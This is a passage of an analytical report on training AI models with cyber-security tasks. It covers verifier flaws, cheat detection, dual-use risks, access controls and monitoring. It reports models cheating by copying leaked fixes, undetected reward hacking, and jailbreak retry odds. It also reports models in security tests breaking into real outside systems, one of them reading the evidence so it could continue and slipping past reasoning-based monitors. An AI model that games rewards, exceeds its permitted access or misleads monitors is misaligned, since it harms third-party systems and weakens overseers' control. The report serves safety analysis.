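The lost rewards are also unlikely to be random. Zhong and colleagues, who tested an earlier version of the loop, describe a task that involved debugging a statistical program. The repaired verifier compared part of the calculation with a reference, so it rejected solutions that used a slightly different but legitimate formula. Training with such a verifier would steer a model away from a class of correct answers.

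In their KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues accepted a repair to the verifier if one reference solution still passed. That solution did not use the standard method of loading custom code, which the task's instructions demonstrated, so this check missed repairs that blocked it. By the final round, every test attack failed, which would have made the verifier look perfect to anyone who checked only the attacks. But every honest solution failed too, although 98 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions had passed at the start.

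The researchers then had a model relax the checks that were too strict. Honest success returned to 98 percent, and the test attacks still failed. A more precise check can therefore sometimes reduce both false accepts and false rejects.

The figures for honest success count whatever the verifier accepts. If the original verifier passed some honest but faulty solutions, a stricter one would be right to reject them, so the drop to 71.2 percent may overstate the number of false rejects.

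Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the verifier. Zhong and colleagues mention one in which the model must erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the verifier can't check whether the model overwrote the file.

### Removing answers before a large training run

A separate sandbox does not help when a model copies a published solution, because the copied file is a valid result. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, models repeatedly cheated this way in Xiaomi's software-repair tasks by downloading newer versions of a project, reading the discussion of a bug, or finding the fix in files left in the environment.

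Such leftovers are easy to create by accident. If developers apply the reference fix while building an environment, traces of it can survive in logs, compiled files and caches. Xiaomi's developers removed these traces and all project history after the buggy version, but kept the outside software needed to build the project. They also blocked network access and told the model not to look for existing solutions.

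A dedicated agent then searched the environments for remaining ways to cheat, starting from examples the developers had already seen, and found many new ones. The developers alternated between cleaning the environments and rerunning the agent until the agent could no longer cheat in any of them. Before reinforcement learning, they had also prepared the model with examples in which the model recognised its own faulty reasoning and returned to the assigned task.

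If the attacking agent can no longer find a cheat, that is encouraging, but a more capable agent might still find one. In one of Zeng and colleagues' KernelBench tasks, the attacking agent failed three times after the last repair and the loop marked the verifier as robust, but Opus 5 then found another way to cheat.

Security tasks need the same cleaning, since some of CVE-Factory's environments still contained the fixes. In a task to reproduce a known crash, the leaked answer would be the original crashing input. Xiaomi's comparison of error type and location would accept that input even if the model had copied it.

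The developers continued to audit attempts during training. For most coding tasks, a grading model also examined the 16 attempts in a group together, and it had access to the code and could run tests. If it found evidence that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero before the advantages were calculated. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training for both versions of the model.

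### What a figure below 2 percent can miss

"Confirmed" here covers only answers that the grading model gave zero reward because they relied on a leaked or outside answer. It leaves out other kinds of cheating, such as a program that passes the tests without solving the task. The grading model examined only coding tasks, and only groups that contained both passes and failures, so the figure is not evidence about cheating on the security tasks.

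The grading model may also have missed some of the cheating it was looking for. If it makes no false accusations,

true share of cheating = confirmed share / detection rate.

Two studies of the cheating attempts in *Terminal Wrench* suggest that detectors catch far fewer cheats without the model's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the attempts, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest attempts. It caught 82 percent of the cheats when it could read the model's full reasoning, but 44 percent when it saw only the actions and their results. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a very small detector that caught 83 percent at the same false-alarm rate. A version trained without the models' reasoning caught 23 percent.

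The table shows what a confirmed share of exactly 2 percent would mean at these detection rates.

| Detection rate | True share of cheating |
|---|---|
| 82% | 2.4% |
| 44% | 4.5% |
| 23% | About 9% |

These are illustrations, not estimates for *MiMo-V2.6*. Xiaomi's grading model could run tests and compare attempts, so it may have detected more. However, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts would report about 5 percent cheating even if there were none. The grading model reported less than 2 percent, so it must have been more cautious about flagging attempts, and a more cautious detector usually misses more cheats.

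Cancelling the rewards of detected cheats also increases the advantage of undetected ones. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts cheat and pass, while the other 8 are honest and fail. The mean reward is 0.5, so each cheat has an advantage of +0.5 before any scaling. If the grading model catches four of the cheats, the mean falls to 0.25, and the advantage of the other four rises to +0.75. The correction still removes half of the undeserved rewards, but it favours the kinds of cheating that the grading model misses. A low and steady share of confirmed cheats could therefore mean that the model being trained rarely cheats, or that it cheats in ways that are harder to detect.

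Trainers could investigate this by planting shortcuts whose use software can reliably recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two types, a hidden solution and readable test files, to measure how often agents use them. Trainers could plant similar shortcuts and compare the recorded uses with the grading model's verdicts to directly estimate its detection rate for those two types of cheating.

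## Who gains from training models on offensive tasks

A model that learns to trigger software flaws can help the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Researchers call a skill or dataset that serves both sides dual use. The worry about offensive training tasks combines four claims:

- Finding a flaw is the first step in both attack and defence.
- A program can judge an attack more reliably than a defence, so training on checkable tasks tends to improve attack more.
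- Small models trained in this way are cheap.
- Once somebody publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training has set, nobody can recall them.

If all four are true, publishing offensive tasks, or models trained on them, could help attackers more than defenders.

### Finding a flaw helps both sides

*SoK*, a November 2026 survey of vulnerability research, divides the field into four tasks: finding flaws, confirming them with a PoV, writing patches and checking patches. Six of the seven researchers behind CyberForge wrote the survey, and they consider only patch writing to be primarily defensive.

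Even a patch can help an attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was. The survey cites a demonstration in which Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write working attacks on browser engines within hours. Such attacks endanger everyone who has not installed the update, and many organisations are slow to do so. The survey also cites a Verizon report, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

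The best objection is that a program's owners can search it before anyone else does. In 2026 vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records of flaws in their own software as in the year before. Third parties, such as outside researchers, published 1.6 times as many. *SoK* concludes that the owners of code seem to have gained the most so far. But attackers don't publish the flaws they find, so these records only allow comparisons between groups of defenders.

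### Programs judge attacks more reliably than defences

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Chismon's reasoning is that an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or a piece of malware contacts its operator, while defensive work often has no such signal. A defensive mistake can also cause the disruption that the defence was meant to prevent, for instance when a patch takes down a company's remote access.

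The studies of patch verifiers point the same way, since many patches that stop a PoV leave the cause in place.

The dates in *SoK* also fit the claim. Autonomous systems found flaws as reliably as experts by August 2025, but did not write patches that reliably until September 2026. *SoK* suggests that much of this gap reflects how rarely anyone reports whether patches are correct. If so, models may be better at patching than the dates indicate. But trainers would still find it hard to reward correct patches, because correctness is hard to measure.

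Chismon was describing the defence of live systems, so the claim is strongest for work such as detecting and stopping intruders. It is weaker for repairing a known flaw, because a trainer can test a patch in a container, where a mistake harms nobody, and CyberForge improved repair with an imperfect check. Checks on attacks can also be poor, as the first browser check in the RECEIPT experiment showed. CTF-Dojo and CyberForge each trained models on either attack or defence, not both, so they don't show whether the same effort would improve attack more than defence.

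### Small trained models are cheap

Lbath and colleagues trained each of their CyberForge models on a single H200, a graphics processor made for data centres. They limited the computing resources needed by training only a small set of added parameters. Their models learned to repair flaws, but the same technique can teach any skill for which there are enough examples. A small model can learn an offensive skill too, as shown by the one that learned to gain administrator access on Linux test systems.

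Attackers already benefit from cheap models. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to publicly available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

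However, these attackers may not have needed specially trained models. The NCSC found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale, but they were also noisy enough to detect easily. Established security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. These findings are good evidence that cheap models help attackers, but they only weakly support the claim that training models on offensive tasks helps them.

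Specialised training may also produce a narrow skill. The Linux model mostly failed on a kind of flaw it had not been trained on, while Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, always succeeded. An attacker with access to a strong general model would have less reason to train a small one.

### Nobody can recall released weights

A company that offers a model only through its own service can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. If people can download a model, the company has no such control over their copies, which they can run privately and train further.

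Open models are close behind closed ones. *SoK* finds that they reach the same scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later. GLM-5.3 followed only four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison on flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 developed a complete exploit in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

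Defenders can download the same weights. This is part of the purpose of CyberForge, in which Lbath and colleagues aim to develop models that defenders can run and adapt themselves. An unchanged model also becomes less useful to attackers as people repair the flaws it can find, if the repairs reach users.

A release cannot be recalled, so a harmful one is permanent. But whether a release is harmful depends on how much attackers and defenders each gain from it.

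### The defenders' case for the same training

Lbath and colleagues argue that attackers had an advantage even before AI, because an attacker needs only one exploitable weakness and can keep trying, while a defender has to secure the whole codebase. Generally available agents can already help attackers. The researchers think the balance will shift back only when automated detection and repair become dependable, and that the main obstacle is a shortage of training data. They conclude that withholding this data would hurt defenders more than attackers.

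A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and both sides have a model that finds each flaw with probability a. The defender searches first and ends up repairing each flaw with probability d. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))²⁰.

In the table, the defender repairs either everything it finds (d = a) or only a quarter of it (d = a/4).

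| Share of flaws the model finds | Attacker's chance if the defender repairs all it finds | Attacker's chance if the defender repairs a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 87% |
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 18% | Over 99% |

Even if the defender fixes every flaw the model finds, a moderately better model helps the attacker at first. The defender gains a clear advantage only when the model misses almost nothing. If most of the flaws it finds go unfixed, no improvement in searching will give the defender that advantage.

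The second possibility is realistic. According to *SoK*, outside maintainers fixed 5 to 26 percent of the reports sent in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 percent in programmes that selected reports carefully. The programmes also differed in other ways, so careful selection may not explain the whole difference.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Two copies of a model will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first removes many flaws that an attacker would have found. An older estimate put the yearly chance that somebody else rediscovers a secretly held flaw at about 5.7 percent, but in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks. If such rediscoveries become common, searching early will protect users better than the table indicates.

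The argument that offensive training helps defenders is strongest for teaching models to repair software and for having owners search their own code for vulnerabilities, but it is a weaker reason to publish every offensive task.

CyberForge doesn't separate the two uses. Lbath and colleagues have published its code and data, and each planted flaw comes with a PoV that a trainer could use to teach attack instead of repair. But the planted flaws don't exist in any released software, so publishing their PoVs doesn't directly endanger anyone.

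### What models can do now

*SoK* rates systems on real software by how much of the work they do without a person and how often their results are correct. "Expert" in the table means results are correct about as often as a human expert's, or about 90 percent of the time if nobody has published a rate for experts. Unless noted, the systems worked on a given target without human help.

| Task | Available to selected partners | Available to anyone who signs up | Open weights |
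|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws | Expert, even in code that people had audited for years | Expert | Expert |
| Writing patches | Expert | Mostly correct | Mostly correct, inferred from other evidence |
| Checking patches | Expert | Mostly correct | Mostly correct, but a person prepares the target or helps when the system is stuck |

Independent firms assessed 1,752 findings from Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6 percent of them. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro produced reports on one company's production code, and 94.5 percent of them were correct.

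These rates measure precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the systems missed. A system could earn the expert rating by finding one real flaw and missing 99 others. That would be enough for an attacker but not for a defender who has to find them all, so the ratings are a better measure of usefulness for attack than for defense.

Repair is the least measured part of the field. The best evidence for systems that check patches comes mostly from their own developers. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for its partners, rolled back 0.53 percent of its fixes. That rate is encouraging, but a partner is more likely to notice a fix that breaks the software than one that stops a crash without fixing the cause.

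The ratings involve some judgment. AI agents gathered and scored the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed it. When the two researchers first rated 16 current results themselves, they agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only 10. After the researchers clarified the rules and the agents rescored everything, they agreed in 15.

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack on an organisation. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test of whole attacks on a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately built an attack path into it. Both of OpenAI's Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

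Progress has been fast. Eight months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier network built by the AI Security Institute, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. But a setup error gave the model a head start, no security team was watching, and the testers had switched off its safeguards. The result is strong evidence of the model's ability under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company.

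The models still fail against many other targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent) in tests run with OpenAI on real systems, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these tests shows how much of the improvement came from security training and how much from better general programming.

### Signs of harm so far

Public records show many more known flaws but no clear change in how soon attackers exploit them. From January to October 2026, organisations published 89,749 vulnerability records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. For flaws that reached the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days, *SoK* found that the median delay had been between 2 and 5 days every year since 2022. Vendors' median time to release a fix had not changed noticeably either.

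The NCSC's reports seem to conflict with this, but the two sources cover different periods and kinds of attack. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts in early November had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in known flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described the increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The data on exploited flaws in *SoK* cover only records published up to mid-July, so they could not show this increase. Many of the new attacks may also never appear in such data, because a forgotten key or an unprotected connection usually has no vulnerability record.

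### Removing attack material from training

One way to limit misuse is to make the model less capable of attack. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent.

The filter doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent but removed only about a sixth of the gain over the predecessor. The rest of the gain probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, or from relevant material that the filter missed. One test of one model can't distinguish between these explanations.

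Filtering has an advantage for a company that publishes its weights, as Moonshot did in November. An ability that the model never learned is missing from every downloaded copy, whereas restrictions on the company's own service don't affect those copies. But anyone with suitable examples can try to teach the model that ability afterwards, and the small training runs described earlier suggest that this need not cost much.

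The filter may also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to find and confirm flaws just as attackers do. A fair assessment would need scores for repair and secure programming with and without the filter. A filter that lowers attack test scores by ten points could be worth using if repair scores are unaffected, but may not be if they fall by as much.

### Restricting who can use a capable model

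Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI has made Astra available more widely but trained it to refuse certain requests. OpenAI reports that in its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

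This reduces the share of successful requests from 41 to 8.5 percent. But a determined user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower if OpenAI notices the repeated attempts and restricts the account, or higher if the user learns from each refusal.

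Restrictions on offensive help also burden legitimate researchers, who may ask for exactly the same help as an attacker when they have to prove that a flaw is real. Stricter rules for suspicious accounts reduce this burden for everyone else but increase it for a researcher whose account OpenAI wrongly considers suspicious.

*SoK* found no measured effect of such access controls on misuse. This doesn't show that the controls fail, since attacks that didn't happen leave no record. But attackers can get around identity checks through the unauthorised resellers that the NCSC described, and open models of similar ability are released within months.

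A delay of a few months is still valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws. By November, outside maintainers had fixed the flaws in 464 of the 1,871 reports (25 percent) that Anthropic sent after a security firm reviewed them, and in 165 of the 3,216 (5 percent) that it sent directly. Some recent reports may need more time. By contrast, three vendors that searched their own code reported shipping many times more fixes than before. Restricted access therefore seems to achieve more when the partners can repair the software themselves.

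### Withholding records of successful attacks

ExploitBench, a test of models' ability to exploit software flaws, withheld some of its experiment transcripts. A transcript of a successful attempt could help someone attack software that still has the flaw, and it could also serve as training data. CTF-Dojo improved models by training them on only 486 successful attempts, so even a modest collection can help someone train a model for attack.

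Withholding transcripts prevents other researchers from checking every verdict, so they have to trust the developers' verifier. Ding and Wu examined the inputs from a complete run and found how often CyberGym's verifier had accepted the wrong crash. Giving the full records to a few independent reviewers would allow some of this checking, but the reviewers would have to protect the files.

A transcript about an older flaw that most users have patched gives an attacker little immediate help, though it may still be useful as training data. A transcript about a flaw still present in working systems is much more dangerous.

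### Security tests that reached real systems

All these measures concern what people might do with a finished model, but a model can also cause harm while its developers are testing it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations.

Anthropic published a detailed assessment of its own cases in September. It covers four incidents in seven test runs, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models were supposed to find a flag on a fictional target but instead gained unauthorised access to real systems, in runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

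Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that interpretation after further experiments, in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it progressively clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

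The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but continued in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

The configuration mistake is unlikely to be the only cause. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

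Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. That makes the 30 percent hard to interpret, but it isn't reassuring, because the models in the original incidents had also written that their environment was simulated when it wasn't.

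These were tests, not training runs, and there is only limited evidence that training caused the behaviour. Anthropic found this kind of biased reasoning in some reinforcement-learning attempts, but it didn't become more common during training. Adding tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced it.

The incidents still matter for training, because a verifier that only checks for the correct flag doesn't detect harm the model does along the way. If a mistake makes a task impossible within its intended limits, only attempts that exceed those limits can earn the reward. Anthropic now tests models on an exercise deliberately broken in this way.

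Training also involves many more attempts than testing, so isolation that works nearly all the time may not be good enough for training. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access and found six runs that reached real systems, or one in 23,500. Xiaomi's training of *MiMo-V2.6* used about 1,000 security attempts per step, so it would pass 23,500 attempts after about 24 steps. Xiaomi's tasks and precautions were different, so this comparison illustrates the volume of attempts and doesn't predict a failure rate for Xiaomi.

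### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's most serious incident came in July, when agents under evaluation attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident as one reason for slowing down. The other was early evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the incident, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if, for example, it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

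The company used the time to strengthen its monitoring and containment. Fortune (2026) reported that the new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause, which is short compared with the five hours of the quickest Zero Energy run but still leaves time for some harm. The limit also applies only after the system detects suspicious activity.

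OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That seems modest for the riskiest runs if the monitors catch dangerous behaviour reliably.

OpenAI's approach may not always work, because part of it relies on a model's written reasoning, which can misrepresent what the model is doing. Anthropic tested its own reasoning-based monitors on the incidents and found they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model repeatedly said it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this too. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

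Despite the August measures, a research model later gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection. This protects outsiders more directly than a monitor that has to recognise an attack in progress, but it doesn't limit what a model can do after release.
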